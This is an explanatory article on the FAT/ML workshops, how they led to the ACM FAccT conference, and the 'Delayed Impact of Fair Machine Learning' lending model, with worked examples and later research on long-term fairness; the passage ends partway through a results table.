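# Fairness, Accountability and Transparency at ICML: The FAT/ML Workshops and "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning"

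## What were the FAT/ML workshops, and how did they lead to the FAccT conference?

FAT/ML, short for "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning", was a series of five research workshops that ran from 2014 to 2018. The workshops covered how people are affected when a computer program helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a visit from the police. In machine learning, a program works out its rules from past data instead of having a programmer write them, and the worry was that this data carries past discrimination with it. The 2015 and 2018 workshops met alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main yearly meetings in the field. Many of the same people then set up their own conference, FAT* (the asterisk is pronounced "star"), which first met in February 2018 and was renamed ACM FAccT in 2020.

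Researchers publish finished work at ICML. According to *32nd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2015), ICML's programme booklet for that year, the committee accepted 270 of 1,037 papers, after three reviews of each. The last two days were given to 20 workshops on late-breaking research and new areas. A workshop's organisers choose a theme, put out their own call for papers and invite their own speakers, while the conference provides a room and, more usefully, an audience. Because the workshops were co-located with the conference, specialists in other parts of machine learning could hear a talk about discrimination without making a separate trip.

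### Fairness as something to measure

The first workshop grew out of concerns raised by a 90-day review of "big data", which President Obama called for at the start of 2014. The review's report warned that automated decisions could have discriminatory effects "even in the absence of discriminatory intent". The organisers' abstract, listed by NeurIPS as *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, took up that warning and named employment, healthcare and policing among the areas where anxiety was growing.

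A model can easily discriminate without anyone intending it to. If an employer trains a model on ten years of hiring decisions by managers who tended to pass over black applicants, the model learns to imitate those managers. Deleting the race column does not fix this, because a postcode carries much of the same information. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, made this point at the first workshop, according to *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a panellist's report on the blog mathbabe.

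Researchers commonly use two quantities to check a model for this. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, such as a loan. The true positive rate is the share selected among only those members of the group who would succeed, such as applicants who would repay. A fairness rule called demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. Another, equality of opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed in 2016, requires equal true positive rates.

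A bank can satisfy equality of opportunity and still fail demographic parity. Suppose it has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 would. It lends to 60 people in A, of whom 56 would repay, and to 30 in B, of whom 28 would. The true positive rate is 70% in both groups (56 out of 80 and 28 out of 40), so the bank satisfies equality of opportunity. But the selection rates are 60% and 30%, so it fails demographic parity. To reach parity without cutting its lending to A, the bank would have to lend to 60 people in B, where only 40 would repay, so at least 20 would default. To satisfy both rules, it would have to lend to 28 people in B who would repay and 32 who wouldn't, which no bank would choose to do. Neither rule accounts for how a default affects the borrower.

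American employment regulators use a rough version of demographic parity called the 80% rule. They treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. In the example, group B's rate is half of group A's.

### Five workshops

Hardt and Solon Barocas ran the first FAT/ML on Friday 12 December 2014 in Montreal, at the conference then known as NIPS and now as NeurIPS. Hardt, a computer scientist, later co-wrote "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning", and Barocas chaired the first FAT*. According to the mathbabe report, the attendees came from law, computer science and policy. Michael Tschantz presented work with Anupam Datta in which they set up fake Google users with clean browsers, identical except for gender. The "men" saw far more advertisements for coaching services aimed at jobs paying over $200,000, though the advertisers, not Google,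 may have been responsible. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed an encrypted paper trail that would let an outsider verify that an institution had applied the same procedure to everyone, even if the procedure itself was flawed. The closing panel debated whether lenders should publish their credit-scoring models, and what feedback loops would follow if they did.

By the second workshop, at ICML in Lille on 11 July 2015, FAT/ML had seven organisers. The call for papers, reposted as *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), lists Barocas and Kroll (Princeton), Friedler (Haverford), Hardt (then at IBM), Carlos Scheidegger (University of Arizona), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (University of Utah) and Hanna Wallach (Microsoft Research).

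The day's programme, listed in the ICML workshop timetable, shows much of where the field came from. Nick Diakopoulos opened with algorithmic accountability in journalism. The rest of the morning was about data mining, the study of finding patterns in large databases. Sara Hajian spoke on mining data without discriminating or invading privacy, and Salvatore Ruggieri on using methods from privacy research to discover discrimination. Toshihiro Kamishima and Kazuto Fukuchi then discussed future directions for "fairness-aware" data mining. These data mining researchers had worked on the subject for years. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova, 2018) describes "a trickle of papers" going back at least to 2008, when Ruggieri and two colleagues published one of the earliest.

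The afternoon talks turned to building fairer classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories such as "lend" and "refuse". Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Isabel Valera, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and Krishna Gummadi presented "fairness constraints". Their method trains a classifier in the usual way but limits how strongly a person's group can be correlated with their distance from the cut-off. Two of the next three talks dealt directly with how much accuracy is lost by making decisions fair, one of them in predictive policing. Venkatasubramanian then chaired a panel with Friedler, Wallach, Fernando Diaz and Mykola Pechenizkiy. The day was more technical than the one in Montreal. Judging by the titles, the speakers treated fairness as a property of one batch of decisions, achieved at some loss of accuracy, and no talk covered what happened to the people afterwards.

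The third workshop met in New York on 18 November 2016, next to two events on transparency. According to Princeton CITP's announcement of one of those events, *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, FAT/ML was for techniques that help developers make their own systems fair and accountable, while the neighbouring workshop was for analysing existing systems, typically from outside. The FAT/ML organisers had some reservations about their own approach. In their *CALL FOR PAPERS* (2016), they asked whether legal definitions of fairness could be translated into algorithms, and who decides what is fair once fairness becomes a goal for a program to optimise. Their list of topics also included the question "Are there any dangers in turning questions of fairness into computational problems?"

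The fourth workshop took place in August 2017, according to SoGood's *Related events*, and almost certainly in Halifax, Nova Scotia. KDD, a leading data-mining conference, met there from 13 to 17 August with a keynote on fairness by Cynthia Dwork, according to ACM's announcement, *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017). *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017), a paper on who should get to define fairness, lists that KDD meeting in its header. The announcement does not include FAT/ML among the workshops it highlights, so the evidence for Halifax is good but circumstantial.

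The fifth workshop returned to ICML, in Stockholm on 14 and 15 July 2018. FAT/ML (2018) asked for papers of at most four pages, not yet published elsewhere. The proceedings were non-archival, so authors could still submit their papers to a journal or conference. The call repeated the question about dangers word for word, but it put a new emphasis on causal inference, the set of methods for working out what would happen if somebody intervened, as opposed to predicting what will happen if nobody does. A model may correctly predict that an applicant will default without helping anyone find out what would make default less likely. The organisers, who in 2016 had wanted to go beyond the 80% rule, now wanted work on systems "directed at altering causal factors" and on definitions of discrimination that go beyond "distributional constraints such as demographic parity".

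A second conference, IJCAI, was in Stockholm at the same time. Its listing, *Workshops*, puts FAT/ML in a "federation" with three workshops on making models interpretable or explainable.

The Stockholm workshop was probably the last in the series. *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI*, an abstract for a NeurIPS workshop planned for later in 2018, describes that workshop as a complement to "the FATML proposal", so someone seems to have been considering another FAT/ML meeting. There is no sign that it took place.

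### A conference of its own

By then FAT*, now called ACM FAccT, was five months old. It was first held on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, with Barocas as general chair and Friedler and Christo Wilson in charge of the programme. According to its press release, the conference grew out of FAT/ML and smaller workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency, and was expected to have more than 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials. Ekstrand reports in *CFP*, the call for the following year, that the conference sold out at 450 and accepted a quarter of the papers it received.

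The two formats suited different stages of a piece of work, which may be why they could coexist for a while. FAT/ML accepted four-page papers on unfinished work. FAT* published full papers in archival proceedings, which computer scientists often treat as the final publication of their research, so presenting there could help them build a career as well as try out an idea. Archival publication could be a problem for legal scholars, because a law review may not want an article that has already appeared. The organisers seem to have allowed for this from the start, since Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles's paper on the "right to explanation" takes up a single page in the 2018 volume, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency*. The 2019 call explicitly let authors go through the same review and publish only an abstract.

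Law and social science were much more prominent than at Lille. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology at Harvard, gave the first keynote, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, gave the second, on when and why discrimination is wrong. Some tutorials in the ACM FAccT programme were labelled "translating". In one, a legal aid lawyer, a statistician and an entrepreneur explained pre-trial detention to computer scientists. In another, Arvind Narayanan explained 21 definitions of fairness to social scientists. A one-day workshop at a machine learning conference probably wouldn't have had room for all this.

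In 2019 the conference moved to Atlanta and affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which has published its proceedings since. The January 2020 conference in Barcelona, ACM FAT* (2020), had separate selection committees for computer science, social science and humanities, and law, though the chairs still described the programme as "centered on computer science". They also added CRAFT (Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency), a set of sessions for criticism of the field itself, with titles such as "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy" and "Deconstructing FAT". An attendee's account, *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), traces the idea to a 2018 NeurIPS workshop on correcting trends in machine learning, and interprets the changes as an admission that these topics need more than a pure computer science view. The conference took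 the name ACM FAccT right after Barcelona.

The conference has continued to meet every year, online in 2021 and in Seoul in 2022, according to the bibliography dblp. In 2025 it met in Greece, and in 2026 in Montreal, where FAT/ML began. A call for papers for 2027 is out. The programme now includes CRAFT sessions, tutorials, social events and a doctoral colloquium as well as papers, and the organisation has issued statements on human rights and on AI in warfare. Attendance figures are harder to find for the last two meetings than for the first.

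Judging from the format, leaving ICML may have narrowed the audience, since a workshop there could reach people who had come for something else, while a separate conference mostly reaches people who already care about the subject. The most detailed criticism by a participant, however, was that the first meeting was still too much like a machine learning conference. In _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, Benthall objected to the "mathematization of ethics" and used one of the two best papers, on the cost of fairness in classification, as his main example. He argued that definitions of fairness conflict, so choosing among them is a political matter that no theorem will settle, and that many of those present were looking for "technical band-aids" for social and economic problems.

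Benthall's best example is "Gender Shades", in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis systems did worst on darker-skinned women. Some of the companies responded by improving their systems' accuracy. Some of the audience saw this as a victory, but others found it hard to celebrate better surveillance. Benthall is less convincing when he says that few papers criticised the big technology companies directly. "Gender Shades" tested commercial products, and the opening session had two papers on discrimination in online advertising, though he may be right that few papers criticised the companies' business as a whole. He also grants that the conference at its best hardly looked like computer science, which was the purpose of the move.

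Some researchers published at both conferences. Lydia Liu and Sarah Dean, for example, co-wrote the "Delayed Impact" paper at ICML in 2018, and both had papers at the Barcelona conference in 2020.

### Decisions that change the data

In "Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing", a paper from the first FAT*, Danielle Ensign, Friedler, Scott Neville, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian looked beyond a single batch of decisions and studied programs that repeatedly tell police where to patrol. In a simple case with two districts and one patrol, the program picks a district each day with odds in proportion to its recorded crime. Officers add what they find to the record used the next day. If one district has slightly more crime, it gets more patrols, which produce more records and lead to still more patrols. In the long run, nearly every patrol goes to that district, even though crime continues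 in the other.

Ensign and colleagues proved why this happens and worked out a repair that discards some of the discovered crimes before they reach the program, with a larger share discarded from a district the more likely the program was to send officers there. The record then settles at the true ratio of crime between the two districts. Reports from residents, which do not depend on where the police are, weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it without such a repair. In this model the crime rates stay constant, and only the police's estimate of them becomes wrong. A loan decision, by contrast, can change the borrower's circumstances, because a borrower who defaults ends up with a lower credit score.

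## What does "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" show?

People usually defend fairness rules by saying that they protect disadvantaged groups, often without a rigorous argument that they do. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines this claim with a mathematical model of a bank that has to follow either demographic parity (equal selection rates) or equality of opportunity (equal true positive rates), and works out how borrowers' credit scores change afterwards. Either rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some cases a rule lowers the average when a bank that only maximised its profit would have raised it.

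### The model

The model covers a single round of lending to two groups, A and B, where A is the disadvantaged group. In each group, a share π(x) of members have credit score x, and the bank lends to a share τ(x) of those members. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), which is the same in both groups.

Each loan has an expected value for the bank, u(x), and an expected effect on the borrower's score, Δ(x). In the lending version of the model, both depend only on the chance of repayment:

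u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

Here u₊ is the bank's profit on a repaid loan and u₋ its loss on a default, while c₊ and c₋ are the points that a borrower gains by repaying and loses by defaulting. The change in a group's average score is then

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where the sum runs over all scores. The bank chooses τ for each group so as to maximise its total profit, subject to whatever fairness rule applies. This will often mean a different cut-off score for each group, which, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, could face legal challenges.

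The sum leaves out people who are refused a loan, so a refusal doesn't change anyone's score in the model. The reason given is that a declined application lowers a real applicant's score much less than a default does. Unfair refusals still widen the gap between the groups, but they don't lower A's average. The model can also include a separate function for the effect of refusal, and the results hold if lending still helps higher scorers more and the unconstrained policy still doesn't lower the group's average.

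The model stops after one round because the designers of a lending system will usually review it at some point, and because over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's choices.

As an invented example, suppose that repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150, so Δ = 225ρ − 150. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so u = 5ρ − 4. On average, a loan raises the borrower's score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds, but it makes money for the bank only if that chance is above 80%.

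| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected score change | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 70% | −0.5 | +7.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | −2.5 | −82.5 | 60% | 20% |

The people in the middle row would benefit slightly from a loan, but the bank would expect to lose money on them.

### The outcome curve

For any given number of loans, lending to the highest-scoring applicants is best for both the bank and the group, because replacing a borrower with a lower-scoring one reduces both the bank's profit and the group's average gain. One number, the selection rate, is therefore enough to describe a policy for group A. The outcome curve plots the change in A's average score against this rate.

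In the example, lending to the top 20% of A raises the group's average by 10.5 points (0.2 × 52.5). The next 20% gain only 7.5 points each, which brings the average gain to its peak of 12. After that, each new borrower loses 82.5 points on average, so the group's gain falls to zero at a selection rate of about 55%. At 60%, lending lowers the group's average by 4.5 points, and lending to everyone lowers it by 37.5.

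The curve is concave (it bends downwards) because its slope at any point is the value of Δ for the next person in line, and each person's score is no higher than that of the person before. It therefore has one peak or one flat top, so a group that gains from a few loans can lose from many.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. A policy causes active harm if the group's average score falls, which in the example happens at any selection rate above 55%. It causes relative harm if the average ends up lower than it would have under the unconstrained policy, which maximises profit with no fairness rule. Under that policy the bank lends to 20% of A, so any rate below 20% or above about 42% causes relative harm. At 50%, for instance, A's average rises by 3.75 points, but it would have risen more without the rule.

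### A bank with no fairness rule

The unconstrained bank lends to 20% of A and 60% of B, and the average score rises by 10.5 points in A and 31.5 in B. Liu and colleagues proved that this policy never causes active harm if a borrower's score can be expected to rise whenever the bank expects to profit from the loan. In symbols, u(x) > 0 implies Δ(x) > 0. The bank makes only loans from which it expects to profit, so Δ is positive for every loan and the total change can't be negative.

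This assumes the bank is more cautious than the borrower's welfare requires. That is plausible for ordinary lending, since a bank can lose the whole amount on a default but earns only the interest on a repaid loan. It is less plausible for a lender that charges very high interest or holds good collateral. Suppose such a lender loses only 0.4 on a default for every 1 it earns on a repaid loan. It expects to profit from anyone whose chance of repaying is above 29%, so it lends to everybody in A, and A's average falls by 37.5 points without any fairness rule. When the assumption fails, harm is possible but not inevitable. A lender that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would lend to 40% of A, which happens to be the best rate for the group.

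Avoiding active harm is also a weak standard. The bank in the example stops at 20%, though group A would gain most at 40%, and the gap between the two groups' averages grows by 21 points. A fairness rule that moved the bank a little above 20% would help.

### Lending too much

Demographic parity can lead the bank to lend far too much to group A. Suppose the bank has to lend at the same rate in both groups and is considering raising that rate from 40% to 60%. Each extra loan loses 2.5 in A and earns 0.5 in B. If A makes up a share g of the population, the increase is profitable as long as 0.5(1 − g) > 2.5g, or g < 1/6.

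If A is 10% of the population, the bank sets both rates at 60% and A's average falls by 4.5 points. If A is 18%, the bank sets both rates at 40% and A's average rises by 12 points. At exactly one-sixth, the bank is indifferent among all rates from 40% to 60%, including the one at which A's average doesn't change.

The smaller minority does worse because the bank would rather make bad loans to a few people than turn away profitable customers from a large majority. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that if lending to A at B's unconstrained rate would lower A's average, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A is a small enough part of the population. They also proved that, under somewhat different conditions, parity leaves A better off than the unconstrained policy does for a range of population shares.

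Equality of opportunity does better in the example. The unconstrained bank lends to 36% of the people in A who would repay and 73% of those in B. Lending to A's middle tier as well raises A's figure to 64%. Only three in ten of the remaining people in A would repay, and only those three count towards the true positive rate. Closing the rest of the gap by lending to more of A would therefore take many loss-making loans. If A is 10% of the population, the bank loses less money by cutting lending to B from 60% to about 53%. It then lends to 40% of A, and A's average rises by 12.

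| Policy | A's share of population | Lending to A | Lending to B | Change in A's average | Change in B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | any | 20% | 60% | +10.5 | +31.5 |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 60% | 60% | −4.5 | +31.5 |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 40% | 40% | +12 | +21 |
| Equality of opportunity | 10% | 40% | 53% | +12 | +27.6 |
| Equality of opportunity | 5% | 55% | 60% | −0.3 | +31.5 |

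Equality of opportunity can cause active harm in the same way (last row). When A is below about 9% of the population, the bank loses less by making even the very bad loans than by turning away customers in B. The harm in this example is tiny, but the general theorem has the same form as the one for parity.

Neither rule is always safer. Liu and colleagues proved that if the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that A's is shifted downwards, and some further conditions hold, then for some range of population shares parity causes active harm and equality of opportunity brings improvement. They also found settings in which the reverse happens. To know which rule is better for a group, one needs the full score distributions of both groups.

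### Lending too little

If the unconstrained bank lends to a smaller share of A than of B, demographic parity never reduces lending to A. Equality of opportunity can reduce it, which is perhaps the paper's most surprising result, since the rule is supposed to help A.

It happens when scores within A are very unequal. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, 80% of A have a score of 5 and 20% have a score of 1, while 90% of B have a score of 5 and 10% have a score of 3. The chance of repaying is proportional to the score, and the bank breaks even at a score of 4. With no rule, the bank lends to everyone with a score of 5, which is 80% of A and 90% of B. A is worse off overall, but the people refused in A are much less likely to repay than the people refused in B. The bank therefore lends to about 95% of the people in A who would repay and only 94% of those in B.

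The bank is therefore treating B unfairly, as judged by true positive rates. It can fix this by lending to some people in B on whom it expects to lose money, or by refusing some good applicants in A. If profit rises linearly with the score and A is a minority, the second option is cheaper, and lending to A falls from 80% to just under 79%. This effect is small with these numbers, but it is harmful, because the people who lose their loans would probably have repaid them.

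### Underestimated scores

The analysis so far assumes that the bank knows everyone's true score. Liu and colleagues also considered a bank that systematically underestimates scores in group A. This bank lends to too few people in A under the unconstrained policy and demographic parity. The same is true under equality of opportunity if the errors meet one further condition. A rule that increases lending can therefore raise it further, to the group's benefit, before it starts to cause harm.

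Suppose the bank in the earlier example mistakes half of A's best borrowers for members of the middle tier. With no rule, it lends to only 10% of A, and A's average rises by 5.25 points instead of 10.5. Any selection rate between 10% and about 48% is now better for A than the unconstrained policy, whereas the range was 20% to 42% with accurate scores. Active harm still begins at about 55%, because the borrowers' true chances of repaying haven't changed.

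This result partly supports the common argument that fairness rules correct for prejudice in the data. But it depends on the bank underestimating A's scores. If the bank overestimated them, it would already be lending to too many people in A, and a rule that increased lending would be more likely to do harm.

### Aiming at the outcome directly

If a fairness rule is meant to improve A's position, a bank could pursue that goal directly. Liu and colleagues propose choosing the policy that raises A's average score the most, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. The bank would then lend to A at the rate where the outcome curve peaks or, if that would cost too much, as close to that rate as the limit allows.

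In the example, with A at 10% of the population, the unconstrained bank earns 28 for every 100 people (counting a repaid loan as 1). If the bank instead lends to 40% of A and keeps its lending to B unchanged, it earns 27 and A's average rises by 12. Under equality of opportunity, A gains the same amount, but the bank earns about 23.7 and refuses some good borrowers in B. Under demographic parity, the bank earns 22 and A ends up worse off.

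On these numbers the alternative is clearly better, but it needs information that the other rules don't. An auditor can check demographic parity by counting loans, but to check the alternative they must know Δ(x), the effect of a loan on a person with each score. Liu and colleagues accept that the alternative's value as regulation depends on how accurately Δ(x) is known. The alternative also ignores group B, so it does little about the gap between the groups, which still grows by 19.5 points in the example. Someone who values equality for its own sake, not just A's average, would have a reason to prefer one of the other rules.

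Liu and colleagues also studied softer versions of the two fairness rules, in which the bank pays a penalty for a gap between the groups instead of having to remove it. The resulting policies lie between the unconstrained policy and the strict rule, and they can work well. For example, when A is 10% of the population, a moderate penalty for unequal selection rates makes the bank lend to 40% of A and 60% of B, the same policy as the outcome-based alternative.

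### The credit-score simulation

To see whether these effects could arise with realistic score distributions, Liu and colleagues ran a simulation based on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003. The data came from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Federal Reserve staff drew a national sample of anonymous credit records in June 2003 and updated it in December 2004 so they could see who had fallen behind on their debts. The simulation used two groups, black and non-Hispanic white, making up 18% and 82% of the population, and counted people as defaulting if they were at least 90 days late on at least one account.

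Liu and colleagues used real scores and repayment records but assumed the consequences of lending. As in the worked example, a repaid loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowered it by 150. They tried two versions of the bank, one that lost 4 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan and one that lost 10 times as much.

At a ratio of 4, demographic parity caused active harm to the black group. Equality of opportunity did not, and its effect on the group's average score was similar to that of the unconstrained policy. At a ratio of 10, neither rule caused active harm. The bank then needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it lends cautiously in both groups, and even equal selection rates don't raise lending to the black group enough to cause active harm. Liu and colleagues suggest that fairness rules may do more good in cases like this, where the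 unconstrained bank is far more cautious than is best for borrowers.

The group that parity harmed was 18% of the population. In the worked example, group A gained 12 points at that same share, and the bank's loss ratio was also 4. The results differ because the scores were distributed differently, so a regulator couldn't rely on a simple cut-off such as one-sixth.

In an abridged version of the paper (2019), Liu and colleagues describe the score changes as "simulated". No bank lent to anyone under these policies, and nobody observed scores going up or down as a result. The simulation shows that demographic parity could cause harm with a real distribution of scores if the assumed gains and losses are about right, but not how often this happens. The result also changes with the loss ratio, which Liu and colleagues chose rather than estimated from any bank's accounts. Liu published the code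 in *delayedimpact*, so readers can try other values.

Liu and colleagues' own data doesn't support the case for fairness rules as a correction for underestimated scores. The Federal Reserve found that black borrowers, on average, fell seriously behind more often than other borrowers with similar scores, though it lacked the data on wealth, employment and education that might have explained why. In this sample, then, the scores seem to have overestimated black borrowers' chances of repaying, if anything. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by giving each group its own repayment curve.

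Researchers still use the model. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts the model's lending dynamics to study when a fairer policy also ends up better for the bank.

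## Do the paper's conclusions hold in more realistic settings?

Liu and colleagues proved that fairness rules can harm a disadvantaged group, not that they usually do. In their credit-score simulation, only demographic parity caused active harm, and only at one of the two loss ratios. Later researchers have relaxed most of the model's assumptions. Their field, now called long-term fairness, studies decisions that change the population facing later decisions. In these newer models, fairness rules can still cause harm, but which rule does so, and how, often differs. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that one-shot approaches to fairness do not adequately capture unfairness over longer periods.

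Demographic parity does harm in the 2018 model by causing too many people in the disadvantaged group to receive loans. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) misdescribe this in *Simulating Eutopia*, where they write that short-term fairness rules such as demographic parity can reduce a disadvantaged group's welfare by denying it opportunities. Only equality of opportunity can reduce lending to that group, which may explain the confusion.

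### More than one round

Liu and colleagues stopped after one round of lending, though they noted that nothing formally prevents applying the model repeatedly. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues did this in "Fairness Is Not Static", presented at the 2020 conference in Barcelona. Their co-author Srinivasan (2020) describes the simulation in *ML-fairness-gym*. Borrowers can return for more loans with higher or lower scores. In the simulation, a bank that equalised true positive rates in every round did not equalise them overall.

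For example, suppose that among applicants who would repay, a bank approves 50% in the first year and 90% in the second, in both groups. Group A has 80 such applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, while group B has 20 and then 80. Over the two years, the bank approves 58% of the applicants who would repay in A and 82% in B, but an auditor who checked each year separately would miss this gap.

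According to Palit and colleagues, D'Amour's team also found that equality of opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while profit maximisation did not. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, equality of opportunity caused no active harm.

Judging a policy over a longer period can also make it look better. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), Miriam Rateike, Isabel Valera and Patrick Forré used the same credit data to look for policies that are fair in the long run. The two groups' loan and repayment rates ended up close together, but they were far apart for the first 20 steps, so a one-round test could have rejected the policy. Equality also may not last once a policy achieves it. In the simple model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone makes two equal groups unequal for a while, and if one group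 has even a very small advantage, network effects can make the inequality permanent.

### Predictions that change outcomes

A bank that lends over many rounds will usually retrain its model on new data that its own earlier decisions have shaped. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general framework for this problem in *Performative Prediction*. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes a default more likely.

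Ordinary machine learning looks for the model θ with the smallest average error on a fixed population. In performative prediction, the population depends on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ). The aim is to minimise the performative risk,

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the model's error on that person. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model would do better on the population that it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex and the population doesn't react too sharply to changes in the model.

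A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk. To adapt another of their examples, suppose that one type of applicant would repay 70% of the time and another 30% if the bank's predictions had no effect. Now suppose that for every 10 points by which a prediction differs from 50%, the true repayment rate moves 2 points in the same direction. Retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which match the true rates. But the bank's average squared error is lower if it predicts 83% and 17%, although the true rates are then 77% and 23%. The exaggerated predictions push people towards outcomes that are easier to predict, but they also lower the second type's repayment rate from 30% to 23%.

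### When a fairer policy also helps the lender

In their November 2026 paper, Valdrighi and colleagues apply this framework to the 2018 lending model and also let a refusal lower the applicant's score. The lender chooses how much weight to give fairness relative to its own losses, sets the best cut-offs for the current population, and keeps them when the same people return with new scores. The researchers ask when giving fairness more weight would have been better for the lender too.

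The main condition is that lending to an applicant at the lender's break-even point, where the expected profit is zero, leaves the applicant, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than the state they would be in if refused. If this holds, giving fairness little or no weight is a mistake, because some fairer policy will do at least as well in the next round on both the lender's outcome and fairness, and strictly better on one of them.

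The bank in the earlier example earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Suppose that when an applicant at 80% repays, their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 85%. The bank can then expect to earn 0.25 on that loan. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. The first loan is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the bank in the next round, while a refusal is worth nothing.

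This condition is enough under what Valdrighi and colleagues call Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls, which aims to reduce the losses of the worse-off group. Under this definition, putting more weight on fairness never reduces lending to either group. Egalitarian fairness aims to close the gap between the groups, and a lender can do that partly by refusing more people in the better-off group. For a fairer policy to pay off in this case, the lender must also gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the other, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

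The difference matters in their simulation, which uses the same FICO credit-score data as the 2018 paper. They drew 500,000 applicants, 12% of them black and 88% white. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, and an applicant who was refused lost 50 points. Under Rawlsian fairness, any weight below about 0.19 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was worse than some higher weight. At 0.19, the cut-off for black applicants fell from about 655 to about 580, while the one for white applicants stayed the same. This threshold of 0.19 rose to 0.27 when repaying a loan added 150 points instead of 75, and fell to 0.09 when it added 37.5.

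Under egalitarian fairness, the lender raised the cut-off for white applicants from around 600 to as high as 700. It did best in the next round by ignoring fairness. Demographic parity is a form of egalitarian fairness, so the encouraging result doesn't apply to the rule that caused harm in the 2018 simulation.

The encouraging result also leaves out what the lender lost on the first round of extra loans, because the comparison counts losses only after scores have changed. And the 50-point penalty for a refusal is large, given that Liu and colleagues considered the real effect small compared with that of a default. With the penalty, a borrower's expected score is higher after a loan than after a refusal if their chance of repaying is above 44%, rather than the 67% needed without it.

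Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's gain doesn't show that borrowers are better off. In an extreme test, they assumed that repaying never raised a score and that a default lowered it by 150 points. As they gave fairness more weight, the lender accepted more black applicants who were likely to default, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. A lender that measured its success by profit gained nothing from this, but one that measured it by the accuracy of its decisions appeared to improve, because people who had defaulted were now easier to refuse correctly.

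### Applicants who change their behaviour

In the 2018 model, nobody works harder to qualify or stops applying. Xueru Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how lending or hiring decisions change the share of each group that is qualified. Being accepted can give people a "leg-up", but it can also reduce their motivation to stay qualified. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, they found that imposing fairness helps only when the leg-up effect is stronger. In the rare cases where the groups would become equal without a fairness rule, imposing one can disrupt that equality.

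Refused applicants may also try to improve. In the simulations in *Equal Improvability* (2022), those closer to the cut-off make more effort. The paper proposes that refused applicants in each group should have the same chance of reaching the cut-off with a limited amount of effort. In one setting, this rule narrowed the long-run gap between the groups, while three other fairness rules widened it.

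Palit and colleagues study the opposite reaction, in which people give up on applying. Their simulator, Eutopia, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose starting characteristics come from a standard income dataset. People apply more often if their group is wealthier and if the lender has recently approved its members, so a group that the lender keeps refusing applies less and less. The lender learns its policy by trial and error over 1,000 training episodes and then runs it for another 3,000.

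Palit and colleagues compared a lender that tries to equalise the two groups' average wealth ("equality of outcome") with one that tries to equalise their true positive rates. These are the results when the lender took account of how applicants would react and paid a penalty for any gap between the groups:

| Lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
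| Profit and equality of opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit and equality of outcome | 4.91 | 47 |

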